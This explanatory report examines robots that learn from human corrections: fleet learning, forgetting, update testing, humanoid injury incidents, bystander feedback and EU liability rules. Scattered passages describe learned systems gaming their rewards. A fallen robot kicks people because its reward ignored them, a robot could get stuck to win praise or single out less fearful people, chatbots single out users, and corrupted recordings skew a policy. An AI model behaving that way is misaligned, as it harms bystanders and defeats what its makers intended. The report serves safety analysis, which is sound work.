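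An explicit rule is easier to inspect than a change to millions of numbers, so somebody could notice that the robot had learned about height instead of laptops. But the checks can't guarantee that the rule captures what the person meant. The rules also don't cover contact force, so they can't directly express "hold her hand more gently".

As robots need less help, makers can give each supervisor more of them. *ARMADA* (2025) suggests this, and reports that takeovers fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Liu and colleagues' method. Suppose one person supervises ten robots, and each needs help at random, 5 percent of the time. While that person is helping one robot, there is a 37 percent chance at any moment that at least one of the other nine also needs help.

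Automatic monitoring can help, but it may miss the same dangers the supervisor misses. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a system that uses people's takeovers to retrain both the policy and its alarm after each round. If supervisors never take over when a robot passes too close to a child, neither the policy nor the alarm will learn from the takeovers that this is dangerous.

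### One correction among a hundred robots

Robots in a fleet can pool what they learn in several ways. AgiBot's robots send their recordings to a central learner. In federated learning, each robot or site trains its own copy of the policy and shares only the changes, which a server combines into a new version for everyone. Subbaraju and colleagues ask when it is safe to share human corrections like this. Their paper offers arguments and a plan for future research but no experiments, so it can't show how often the problems it describes would occur.

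Their main counterexample involves three robots that each help a person fit a panel. Someone guides robot A's arm away from their hand. Robot B completes many easy insertions and receives only reports of success. Someone asks robot C, which has a different gripper and works at a different height, to slow down. If the server combines all three lessons, the average success rate may rise while robot A becomes worse at avoiding hands. Robot C's timing may also be dangerous elsewhere. For example, a robot with a different grip might let go of a panel while a person is still holding the other end.

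Simple averaging shows how a safety lesson can almost disappear. If one robot in 100 shifts its stopping response by 1.0 and the rest don't change, the shared shift is

$$\frac{1.0+99\times0}{100}=0.01$$

If 1.0 means stopping 10 centimetres further from a hand, a robot using the shared version stops only 1 millimetre further away. The robot that received the correction also loses nearly all of it if the shared version replaces its own.

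Many federated systems also give more weight to robots with more data. If the corrected robot contributes five examples and each of the others contributes 500, the shared shift falls to about 0.0001. The correction could build up over many rounds, but only if people kept making it. With equal weights and the correction repeated every round, the fleet would need about 69 rounds to learn half of it.

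Real neural networks don't behave this simply, because averaging their internal numbers doesn't exactly average their behaviour. Pooling the recordings is also different from averaging the changes. If only the corrected robot has seen a hand near the panel, its recordings may determine what the shared policy does in that situation, as three corrupted recordings did in the Lego brick experiment. So the risk of dilution depends on how the robots share what they learn and whether the other robots' data covers similar situations.

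Giving corrections extra weight would reduce dilution, but it would also spread mistakes. In the laptop example, a whole fleet might start carrying coffee too high. Subbaraju and colleagues therefore want each correction to be stored with how the person gave it, what they were probably trying to change and how certain that interpretation is. "Stop" might then become a general safety rule, while "slower, please" might apply to only one robot.

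### Losing old lessons

A robot can also lose a correction when its maker retrains it on newer data, much as the Pong program forgot to avoid its forbidden zone. Once a robot has learned to stop for hands, nobody needs to take over in those situations, so new recordings contain fewer examples of what to do.

Limited storage makes this worse. If a robot makes 100 attempts a day and the maker keeps only the latest 500, a correction from Monday will be gone by the end of Saturday. Liu and colleagues tried five ways of choosing what to delete when there was room for only 500 attempts, about 15 percent of the total in one task. Deleting the attempts with the fewest takeovers was the only method that did at least as well as keeping everything, and it worked better than deleting the oldest attempts.

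This is a good reason to keep old takeovers, although the comparison measured task success, not whether the robot still avoided hazards. If the maker starts each round of training from the original model, as Physical Intelligence does, the robot must relearn every correction from the stored recordings, so deleting a correction's recording removes it completely.

### Testing updates and undoing them

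Subbaraju and colleagues want each receiving robot to test an update before using it. The robot's software would compare the old and new policies from the same starting situations, with that robot's gripper and surroundings. Some tests could use a model that predicts what would happen, and supervised trials on the physical robot would cover some of what the model fails to predict. The tests would measure success, contact force, how well the robot supports shared loads and how quickly it responds to an interruption.

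Makers would also need to check the worst result in the fleet. If an update raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on 99 robots and lowers it by 50 on the hundredth, the average still rises by 4.45 points.

Each test needs enough attempts to reveal a problem. Suppose a new version hits a person's hand in 5 percent of the situations where it should stop. In 20 attempts, the number Lu and colleagues used per task, there is a 36 percent chance of seeing no collision. It takes 59 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent. Checking 100 different hazards would then take 5,900 attempts, or about 98 hours at one minute each. Physical tests on this scale would be possible only for occasional releases, not for updates as frequent as AgiBot's.

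If a problem appears later, the maker can return the robot to an earlier version (a rollback). This is quick if the maker has kept that version, but it removes any good corrections the robot has learned since. It also doesn't remove the bad lesson from the shared model, so the next update may bring that lesson back.

Removing one robot's contribution from a trained model is harder. Subbaraju and colleagues warn that approximate methods for doing this can leave some of the unwanted behaviour behind. They recommend checking the result with the same safety tests, because a model's internal numbers can change a lot without its behaviour changing enough. The maker would also have to remove the original recordings, or the model could learn the same behaviour again in the next round of training.

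### Corrections recorded at home

Corrections can reveal private details, such as the layout of a workspace, someone's habits or a task they find difficult. A person with a tremor might repeatedly push a robot to make it hand over cups more slowly. Even if the recordings stay in the home, someone who sees the changes to the robot's policy may be able to infer some of these details.

Privacy protection can conflict with safety. Hiding individual contributions from the server makes it harder to find the robot that sent a harmful one, whether by mistake or on purpose. Adding random noise to the shared changes also protects privacy, but in the earlier example, noise of around 0.05 would obscure a shared shift of 0.01, so the fleet would lose what little remained of the safety lesson. Rare corrections are the hardest to handle, since they may reveal the most about a person and also matter the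 most for preventing harm.

Subbaraju and colleagues suggest keeping very specific corrections on the robot that received them and sharing only less sensitive information. The robot at home would then learn to slow down for the person with a tremor, but a robot from the same maker in a hospital or café would still hand that person hot drinks at its usual speed.

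## How have users and bystanders been affected so far?

On 12 November 2025, a robot performing at a science museum in the Chinese city of Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth during a kindergarten trip. Her mother reviewed the museum's camera footage and described it to the business news outlet 第一财经 (*5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元*, 2026). She said the robot, controlled by a staff member, approached the children, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun round, hitting the girl as she stood still. The girl lost four teeth, needed three stitches and lived mainly on liquid food for over half a year.

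The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake with the controls. According to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), in the news weekly 中国新闻周刊, the operator was a trainee whom a technology company had posted to the museum. No barrier, cordon or attendant kept the children back. The robot came from Unitree, whose humanoids appear in many such shows. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it had learned to kick people.

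### Eight incidents and their causes

The table lists this injury and seven other incidents. It leaves out Tesla's cars, which a US regulator is investigating. The H1 and G1 are humanoid robots made by Unitree.

| What happened | Who was affected | Was a learned policy in control? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022: a delivery robot drove under police tape into a crime scene | Onlookers, with no reported injury | Unknown | Open |
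| Reported May 2025: an H1 thrashed about during a test | Workers nearby | Unknown | Reportedly badly tuned balancing software |
| November 2025, Xiangyang: a Unitree robot kicked a girl | Spectator, aged 5 | A person was steering | Operator error, according to the museum |
| December 2025: a robot kicked the man whose movements it was copying | Its operator | Partly: he steered it through a neural network | Open, though the robot lagged behind his movements |
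| February 2026, Chengdu: a humanoid left its planned path and knocked someone over | Elderly spectator, bruised | Unknown | Open |
| February 2026: a G1 fell, flailed and kicked a man in the nose | Apparently its operator | Possibly | Open |
| March 2026, Shaanxi: a Unitree robot struck a boy in the face as it spun round | Spectator | Unknown | Open |
| June 2026, Urumqi: a robot, probably a G1, kicked a boy in the abdomen | Spectator, not seriously hurt | A person was reportedly steering | Open |

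No independent technical investigation of any of the eight cases appears to be public. The museum's explanation comes closest to a finding, but the museum had an interest in blaming someone it didn't employ.

The robot that kicked a boy in Urumqi was probably under remote control, but this is not certain. 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report based on Chinese media, says the park's manager was operating the robot. The Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) attributes a similar claim to the boy's parents, so both accounts may come from the same complaint. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) reports that a Chinese newspaper phoned the park to ask, but somebody hung up. The park posted videos of the robot wearing a sign with an apology that blamed its kung-fu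 master. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, an entry in a public collection of such cases, leaves the cause of the kick open.

Remote control and learning can also occur together. In the December case, the man wore a motion-capture suit, and a neural network converted his movements into the robot's. Futurism's *Hacky Sack* relays the original poster's explanation that this caused a slight delay. The man chose to kick, and the network determined how the robot carried out the kick. If he had already stepped into the robot's path by the time its leg came up, the delay could explain the blow without the network having learned any unwanted behaviour. At the shows, too, an operator may trigger a kick that a trained policy then carries out while keeping the robot balanced.

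The delivery robot may have had a human supervisor too. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it as hesitating and then deciding to cross the police tape. But they also explain that street robots often depend on remote staff to settle uncertain cases, and a video from the pavement can't show whether a staff member told this robot to continue.

### The robot that kicked while getting up

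The Unitree G1 that fell in February is the best candidate for a case where learned behaviour hurt someone. A man tried to catch the robot as it tipped over, and it kicked him in the nose while thrashing on the ground. Futurism quotes an explanation that the robot had been trained with reinforcement learning to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. Kenh14's Vietnamese report *Robot hình người của Trung Quốc mất kiểm soát* identifies the source as Eren Chen, who says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company. Chen was commenting on a video and may have had no access to Unitree's training.

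His explanation is plausible, because the laundry robot's reward had the same omission. If a policy earns reward for standing up quickly, and nobody is near the robot during training, a wild swing of the leg doesn't reduce the reward. Kenh14 also cites other videos in which fallen G1s fling their limbs about while trying to get up. Because several robots have behaved similarly, a broken part in this one is a less likely cause.

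But it doesn't exclude a rule written by an engineer, or a routine that kept playing after the fall. Something like the second may have happened at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that a robot there fell over and kept making kung-fu kicks while the performers backed away.

Unitree could test fairly cheaply whether a G1's training makes it hit people nearby as it gets up. It could knock a G1 down 100 times beside a padded dummy that records blows, retrain the policy that controls how it gets up with a penalty for hitting the dummy, and repeat the test. If the blows became much rarer, the original training would be the likely cause. Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to suspect training in the February case, but there is less reason to suspect it in the other seven.

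### What incident reports leave out

Robots hit six of the people in the table. Four were spectators, three of them children and one elderly, and the other two were apparently operating the robots. A video of a robot kicking a child spreads much further than one of a robot kicking a technician, so these cases don't show that robots hit children more often than adults.

The amount of press coverage also doesn't match how badly people were hurt. The boy in Urumqi wasn't seriously hurt, but the video of him spread abroad within days. The girl in Xiangyang lost four teeth, but the national reports on her case date from nine months later, when her family and the institutions involved were arguing about compensation. The AI Incident Database lists 27 reports about a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in 2016, but only two about a robot that smashed a glass booth at a trade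 fair that year and injured a visitor.

Nobody can calculate a risk from these cases, because nobody has published the number of shows or the hours that robots spent near people. Forecasts cited by 中国新闻周刊 put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and over 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows also grew tenfold and injuries grew fivefold, the risk per show would halve even as news reports of injuries increased. But rental income is a poor guide to the number of shows when robots are getting cheaper.

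The reports also contain almost no information about training, so readers can't tell from them whether a robot's behaviour was learned. US regulators can demand that Tesla provide records of software changes, but none of the reports about the humanoids mentions anyone obtaining such records.

Summaries of incidents can make the causes look clearer than they are. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and publishes AI-generated summaries of them. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes the H1 as having "attacked" an engineer, although the same entry attributes the thrashing to badly tuned balancing software. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) calls the Chengdu collision a malfunction, while 中国新闻周刊 says only that the robot suddenly left its path. OECD's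 *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes the boy's injury to a failure to detect him. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* describes the robot approaching the audience with swinging arms, but not whether it had any means of detecting people.

The OECD monitor also classifies the Xiangyang kick as an AI incident because the use of an AI system caused harm (*Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, 2026). That category is sensible for measuring how often robots hurt people, but not for counting cases of AI misbehaving, since it includes this kick, which resulted from a trainee's mistake with a remote control.

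The record is still good enough to justify some precautions. A solid barrier would probably have protected all four spectators, whether the cause was a person, the robot's control policy or a loose wire. An amusement-park manager who spoke to 中国新闻周刊 under a false name said that his park bans large, fast movements near children and assigns both an operator and a safety attendant to every show. He said the industry has no common standard, so such precautions depend entirely on the venue's goodwill.

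### Why bystanders are worse placed than users

A user can learn how a robot works, decide whether to have one, and usually switch it off. A visiting neighbour has none of these advantages. Spectators at a show are somewhere in between, since they chose to watch a robot but not to stand close enough to be kicked. In Xiangyang, the kindergarten decided for the children that they would watch the robot.

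Even people who work with a robot can find it hard to stop. During the H1 test, only a complete power cut ended the thrashing. The man who grabbed the falling G1 was apparently its operator, and he was still kicked in the face. A passer-by would probably not know whether a robot has an emergency stop or where it is, and reaching for it might be the most dangerous thing to do.

Bystanders also have little influence on what a robot learns, because company staff or customers usually supply the demonstrations, success labels and takeovers. A visitor's annoyance affects what the robot learns only if one of these people notices it.

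Obstruction is easy to overlook because nobody gets hurt. Yu and colleagues cite field observations of pedestrians clearing obstacles for stuck robots, pushing delivery robots through snow, and interrupting their work to let one pass. A manufacturer's data may show all of these incidents as successful deliveries.

Robots that block pavements are likely to affect wheelchair users more than other pedestrians. If a robot 40 centimetres wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.5 metres wide, it leaves 55 centimetres on either side. Most pedestrians can squeeze past or step into the road, but someone in a wheelchair 65 centimetres wide can't fit through the gap and may not be able to get down the kerb. The trip would still count as safe in collision statistics because the robot hit nobody, and if the wheelchair user turns back, the robot's cameras may not record how long they waited.

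The evidence about fear is thinner. The mother in Xiangyang says the scar has affected her daughter psychologically, and the performers at the sports day backed away. Yu and colleagues mention that San Francisco residents called for a ban on delivery robots soon after the robots appeared, partly over public safety and partly over jobs. People frightened enough to take another route are especially hard to study because researchers watching the robots don't see them.

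Cameras affect everyone who walks by, including people who never notice the robot, and even an ethics-approved study can't easily avoid this. Yu and colleagues filmed passers-by from about five metres away without asking them first, which local rules allowed, and blurred identifying features afterwards. When people spoke to the robot, a researcher was listening through a video call. Interviewees received an information sheet, but the researchers did not explain the remote-control method to them beforehand.

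### Asking passers-by for help

Yu and colleagues studied whether strangers would help an uncertain robot without feeling obliged to. They built a white box on wheels, about the size of a delivery robot, with an "on delivery" sign. Two researchers secretly operated it on a university campus in Sydney and made it stop in front of a puddle with leaves in it. A pair of lenses then flipped open on top. Anyone who bent down and looked through them saw a picture with the puddle highlighted and a request for advice, which they could answer by speaking.

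In 15.5 hours, the researchers counted 29 times when people helped, 17 of which involved groups. The foot traffic estimates below are the average flow at each place multiplied by the hours of the trial.

| Place | People passing, roughly | Occasions of help | People passing per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the edge of campus | 2,850 | 14 | 200 |
| Main pedestrian route | 9,300 | 10 | 930 |
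| Courtyard | 1,050 | 5 | 210 |

These ratios understate people's willingness to help, because the robot wasn't waiting at the puddle the whole time and most people walked past without noticing it. The researchers measured foot traffic from only 15 minutes of video at each place. Still, help was rare, and rarest where the most people passed. Neither a waving flagpole nor a two-note beep brought much more help.

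The interviews partly explain this. Of 21 people who noticed the robot but left, nine hadn't realised it needed help and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood it was in difficulty but didn't step in, five because it was somebody else's property and one because touching it seemed rude. A robot that learned from whoever stepped in would therefore get little input from considerate people and more from confident ones, who may include children like those who blocked the robot in Osaka for fun.

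Most of the helpers enjoyed themselves. They laughed, called the robot cute and told it to keep going. Ten said they trusted it more afterwards and only one trusted it less, even though it had got stuck at an obstacle that people found easy to identify. A robot rewarded for strangers' goodwill might therefore earn more reward by getting stuck more often, much as praising a learner for recovering from mistakes can reinforce the mistakes. Yu and colleagues did no training, so they did not observe this effect.

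Four helpers said they wanted to contribute to the robot's training, but the robot learned nothing, and a researcher with a gamepad made it move again. Yu and colleagues are also concerned that commercial robots could come to rely on unpaid labour from the public, and that some of the help would be unreliable. "Yeah, just keep going" is good advice at a shallow puddle, but a helper bending over a pair of lenses may not see a cyclist coming from behind.

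### Can a robot learn from a worried face?

A robot could watch bystanders' faces if they rarely speak to it. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) propose that robots detect their own mistakes from people's confusion, smirks and giggles. Training could then reduce the reward when a mistake is detected, which would give bystanders some influence.

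Researchers used webcams to record people's faces as they reacted to 46 short videos at home. Forty of the videos showed failures by humans or robots, and six showed a task going well. The dataset contains 2,452 recordings of 54 people. The researchers then trained a small neural network to judge from a single frame of a recording whether a failure had occurred.

They labelled the frames in three ways. In the first, two researchers marked when a person visibly reacted. In the second, they counted every frame from six failure videos as a reaction and every frame from the six successful ones as neutral. In the third, they split each recording at the moment of failure.

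| Labelling method | Precision on people seen in training | Performance on a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reactions, marked by hand | 95.7% | No better than chance |
| Failure videos against successful ones | 95.1% | 63.7% on average |
| Before and after the failure | 90.0% | No better than chance |

The last column matters most for bystanders, because a robot in the street mostly meets people it has never seen before. To test the network on new people, the researchers left one randomly chosen person out of the training and repeated this four times, so the 63.7 percent is based on only four people. The best result was 85.7 percent, which suggests that some faces are much easier to read than others. Bremers and colleagues suggest training the network further to adapt it to each new person. This could work for the owner of a household robot, but probably not for a pedestrian, who at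 1.4 metres per second covers the last five metres to a robot in under four seconds.

When a robot rarely makes mistakes, most of the network's alarms can be false. Suppose the robot makes a mistake in ten of 1,000 moments, and the network is right 64 percent of the time whether or not there was a mistake. It catches about six of the ten mistakes and raises about 356 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are real. At 95 percent accuracy, the share is only 16 percent. A policy trained on these alarms would mostly receive penalties for things unrelated to its behaviour, such as a pedestrian reading bad news on a phone.

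Laughter is particularly hard to interpret. Some people in the dataset laughed at failures while others looked worried. In Sydney, groups laughed when they discovered the robot was stuck, and laughed again when it started to move. If the software treated laughter as approval, it would reward getting stuck, and if it treated it as a sign of failure, it would penalise the recovery.

Bremers and colleagues found that some participants never showed a reaction, even though they were paid to watch. On a street, a robot watching for reactions would also miss people who are looking elsewhere, wearing a mask or standing behind it. A blind person may not know what the robot is doing until it touches them, and Parkinson's disease can make a frightened face look calm. People who pass the same robot every day may stop reacting to close passes even though they are no safer.

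The dataset also leaves out many of the people most at risk. Participants' known ages ranged from 18 to 63 and averaged about 28, so it contains no children and few older people, while all four injured spectators in the incident table were children or elderly. The researchers excluded 55 of the 109 people they recruited, some because they reacted to too few videos and others because of bad lighting, poor video or the wrong posture, which are all normal conditions on a pavement. They also chose only non-violent videos, which was reasonable for the volunteers' sake, but the dataset therefore probably contains few reactions like those of parents watching a robot kick a child.

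Using facial expressions as a reward could create new problems even if the network read them perfectly. A robot could avoid penalties by passing behind people unseen, or by passing closest to those who show the least fear. Nobody has reported a robot that learned this, but Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to single people out in a similar way.

People's reactions would be more useful as an alarm. If several people near a robot suddenly looked frightened or jumped back, the robot could slow down or stop and save the recording for a person to review. It would get no reward for smiles or blank faces. A false alarm would then waste some time instead of distorting the policy, although a robot that stops too readily could block the pavement. The robot would also have to film the faces of everyone nearby, including people who would never have agreed to it.

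## Who is responsible for what a robot has learned?

In a hypothetical case, a woman lives alone with a robot that learns from her corrections. It pauses at her kitchen doorway until its cameras show a clear hall. She finds this slow, so she pushes it each time. The maker retrains its policy every night, and after three weeks the robot goes through the doorway without slowing down. Then a neighbour visits, and the robot collides with him and spills hot soup on his arm.

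The maker decided how the robot would learn, the owner taught it the shortcut, and the neighbour had no part in either. Who should be held responsible for the burn depends on what the maker and the owner could have foreseen, and on whether people should have to pay for harm they couldn't have foreseen.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a learning machine does harm, it may be unfair to blame anyone. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With ordinary products, the instructions pass this control from the maker to the user. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down his house is responsible, because everybody knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user could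 have expected it.

A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this arrangement. Its rules change after the sale, so no manual can describe what it will do. Neither the user nor the maker of a neural network can look up what it has learned. Matthias adds that an error doesn't show that the programmer did anything wrong, because errors are part of learning by trial and error. In his example, a robot pet runs into a small child after discovering that galloping saves battery power, though the maker didn't program the gallop and the parents didn't ask for it.

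Matthias thinks people won't give up machines that learn, because fixed programs can't do the same jobs. He concludes that morality and law have to deal with a growing number of harms where nobody had enough control over the machine to be blamed.

In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) also start from the limits of prediction, but they trace these limits to the background assumptions that must hold for a robot to learn from experience. These assumptions are conjectures. The paper analyses responsibility for damage in light of these limits and outlines research that would help people anticipate harmful errors and cope with them.

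In the soup case, the nightly training rests on the assumption that a hall that was empty 60 times will be empty the next time. It also rests on the assumption that a push means "this is safe", when it may mean "I'm in a hurry". The maker can't predict which home these assumptions will fail in, but it can know that the robot depends on them.

This supports the view that whoever releases a learning robot accepts the uncertainty that comes with it. If a maker sells 10,000 robots and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of learning a dangerous shortcut, it should expect about ten such robots a year. The chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out a particular error. But we blame a driver who speeds past a school even though he couldn't have known which child would run out. Matthias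 concedes that a company might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

The soup case supports this reply. The maker let pushes change the robot's behaviour when it could have foreseen that some owners would be impatient, and it could have made the pause a fixed rule. The owner's share of the blame depends on what she knew. If the robot's app warned her that each push would shorten the next pause, she could have foreseen the result, but without a warning she had little reason to expect it.

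Matthias's argument would be stronger if the owner had pushed the robot only at a glass door, where she could see that nobody was on the other side, and the robot had then applied the lesson to the kitchen doorway. Each push would have been sensible. If the maker had also tested carefully for this kind of mistake and found none, blaming either of them would be harsh.

The neighbour would still have a burnt arm, though. Matthias mostly treats moral blame and legal liability together, but separating them closes much of the responsibility gap he describes. A maker can owe compensation without having done anything wrong, because it chose to sell the robot, profits from the sales and can spread the cost. If all ten shortcuts in the example led to claims of €20,000, the cost would be €20 per robot per year.

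### The neighbour's claim against the maker

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires makers to compensate people for damage from a defective product, even if the maker wasn't careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A robot sold in October 2026 stays under the old 1985 directive, even if it learns an unwanted behaviour in 2028, unless a court treats a later software update as a new product.

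The neighbour can claim even though he never bought the robot. He has to show that it was defective, meaning less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court has to consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning, and how people will foreseeably use the robot, which surely includes pushing it when it is slow.

The maker could try several arguments:

| Maker's argument | Effect under the directive |
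|---|---|
| The owner taught the robot to do it | None on what the maker owes the neighbour |
| The robot was safe when we sold it | Fails if the defect comes from software, updates or a connected service under the maker's control |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | A valid defence if true, but countries may exclude it in some cases |
| The neighbour was careless | May reduce or remove the compensation |

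The second argument is very weak because the robot is retrained every night on the maker's servers. It would be stronger if the robot learned entirely on its own computer and the maker could not update it. Even then, the neighbour could reply that the robot was defective from the start, because its design let a few pushes remove a safety pause.

The third argument is the closest the directive comes to Matthias's gap. But it depends on what science could have discovered while the maker controlled the product, not on what the company knew. Researchers have already published experiments in which robots misinterpreted people's pushes and programs lost safe behaviour they had learned, so the maker would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the problem.

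If the robot had scalded its owner instead, she might receive less. A court may reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, so if it found her 40 percent responsible, she might receive €12,000 on a €20,000 claim. The neighbour could claim the full amount from the maker for the same burn.

The neighbour still has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. Few people could prove how a neural network came to skip a pause, so the directive makes this easier. Once his claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and he has shown that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions. But the court can only order the maker to disclose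 evidence it has, and the directive doesn't require any company to keep its training records.

Some harms to bystanders fall outside the directive, which covers only injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property and loss of private data. A wheelchair user who has to turn back because a robot is blocking the pavement would get no compensation under it, and neither would a child who is badly frightened but has no diagnosis.

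The time limit also suits learning robots poorly. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if the robot learned the behaviour recently. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but learning that the maker planned from the beginning may not count as one.

### Should the trainer pay?

In a February 2017 resolution asking the European Commission to propose new laws, the European Parliament suggested that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Under this principle, three weeks of pushes would count heavily against the owner, and three months would count more. The directive takes a different approach.

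The time someone spends training a robot is a poor measure of their influence on it. A few corrupted recordings were enough to stop the robot arm in the Lego experiment, while someone could spend months teaching a robot to be careful. An owner also can't inspect what the robot has learned from her, and she may not be able to pay for a serious injury.

The principle has some appeal when an owner deliberately teaches a robot to barge into people, since it would be odd for the maker to bear the whole cost. The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so the neighbour could sue such an owner separately, and the maker might be able to recover some of its costs from her. But the maker could also count as a trainer under the Parliament's principle, for example if it supplied thousands of hours of demonstrations and the owner supplied 60 pushes.

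### Rules for machines that keep learning

Compensation comes after an injury, whereas the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery before anyone can sell it. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their makers have to:

- assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves as intended;
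- prevent the machine from acting outside its defined task and movement space;
- prevent changes to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes during learning;
- make sure that people can correct the machine at all times.

The robot in the soup case would probably break the third requirement, since its training removed a pause that protected people. This would also help the neighbour get compensation, because a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.

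The regulation requires a stricter assessment when a self-evolving system performs a safety function. If a fixed program stops the robot for people and a learned policy only steers it, the policy doesn't trigger this requirement. That gives makers a useful reason to keep the most important safety functions out of the learning process.

But the regulation may not cover a home robot. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and it doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly one, and a humanoid that does the laundry might be too, although it could do far more damage.

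Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. In the soup case, the robot's behaviour similarly affects what it later learns from. Once the robot stops pausing, the owner stops pushing it, so the new recordings show it crossing the doorway quickly without complaint, and the next version learns from them. Lawyers could still argue about whether a quick crossing is a "biased output".

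Amendments in 2026 have made Article 15 of the AI Act less relevant to robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery to another section of the Act's list of product laws, which allows the Act's technical obligations to be excluded, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. A robot that counts as machinery therefore probably won't have to meet Article 15 directly, though the Commission could write similar requirements into the machinery rules.

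A home robot that is exempt from the machinery rules because it is a household appliance might still have to meet Article 15, because nearly every home robot has Wi-Fi and radio equipment was in the part of the original list to which the article applies directly. The radio listing would matter only if the radio rules required an outside body to assess the robot.

US regulators can act against a dangerous product without waiting for an injured person to sue. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to repair, replace or refund a product that presents a substantial hazard, although most recalls are voluntary. NHTSA has similar powers over cars, and Tesla's recall over rolling stops was a software update. An update could also remove the soup robot's shortcut, but the robot might learn it again if the owner keeps pushing.

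### What an investigator would need

Somebody has to find out why the robot didn't stop, whether a law is about compensation or recalls. Winfield and colleagues propose that every robot carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store camera images, sound, joint positions, the robot's location, its battery and network status, and its software's high-level decisions.

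Investigators would then use why-because analysis, which links an accident to its causes in a diagram. They test each link by asking whether the event would still have happened without the suspected cause. In Winfield and colleagues' imaginary investigation of the care robot that didn't call for help, the team finds that a cleaner's disinfectant had damaged the robot's sensors and that the robot had lost its connection to the home's central hub. It had asked the woman aloud for help with the connection, but she probably didn't understand the problem.

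A recorder was enough there because none of the causes was learned. In the soup case, a recorder could show that the sensors worked and that the policy commanded full speed. But it would keep only recent data, like a flight recorder, which typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and the pushes that taught the robot the shortcut began three weeks earlier. The data that Winfield and colleagues propose to record also don't include policy versions or training records, which an investigator would need to find out what the robot learned and from whom.

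| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Event log | What the robot sensed, what the policy commanded, and whether a person was steering |
| Current and earlier policy versions | When the robot stopped pausing |
| Training data, with the source and time of each correction | Which lessons could have caused the change |
| Training software and settings | Whether the change still happens without those lessons |

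The investigator doesn't have to test all 21 nightly versions. If the oldest version pauses and the newest doesn't, she can test one in the middle, rule out half of the range and repeat. Five rounds are enough to find the night when the behaviour changed, provided that it changed once and clearly. A gradual change would take more work, because she would have to test each version many times at the doorway.

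Next, she would retrain the policy several times without the owner's pushes, to check whether they caused the change.

This test can fail when robots in different homes share what they learn. If impatient owners in two homes both pushed their robots through doorways, either set of pushes might have been enough to remove the pause. Taking out either home's data alone would then change nothing, so neither owner would appear to have had any influence, although together they caused the behaviour. The investigator would have to take out both sets of pushes at once, and she would think of doing so only if she could see from the records where similar lessons came from.

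The EU's machinery rules will require makers to enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years, and to keep data on the safety-related decisions of self-evolving machines for one year. These logs exist only so that authorities can check whether a machine meets the rules, so it is unclear whether an injured visitor could get them. The visitor has three years to sue, and the one-year data may be gone by then. The logging requirements don't specifically cover the demonstrations and corrections that shaped the policy.

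Better records would reduce privacy. To know who taught a robot something, the maker has to record who in a home gave each correction, and that person may be a child or a guest.

It is also unclear who would investigate an accident. When Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2020, Britain had no body for robot accidents comparable to its Air Accidents Investigation Branch. They recommended a team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and an engineer from the robot's manufacturer. The engineer has a conflict of interest but may be the only person who can interpret the data.

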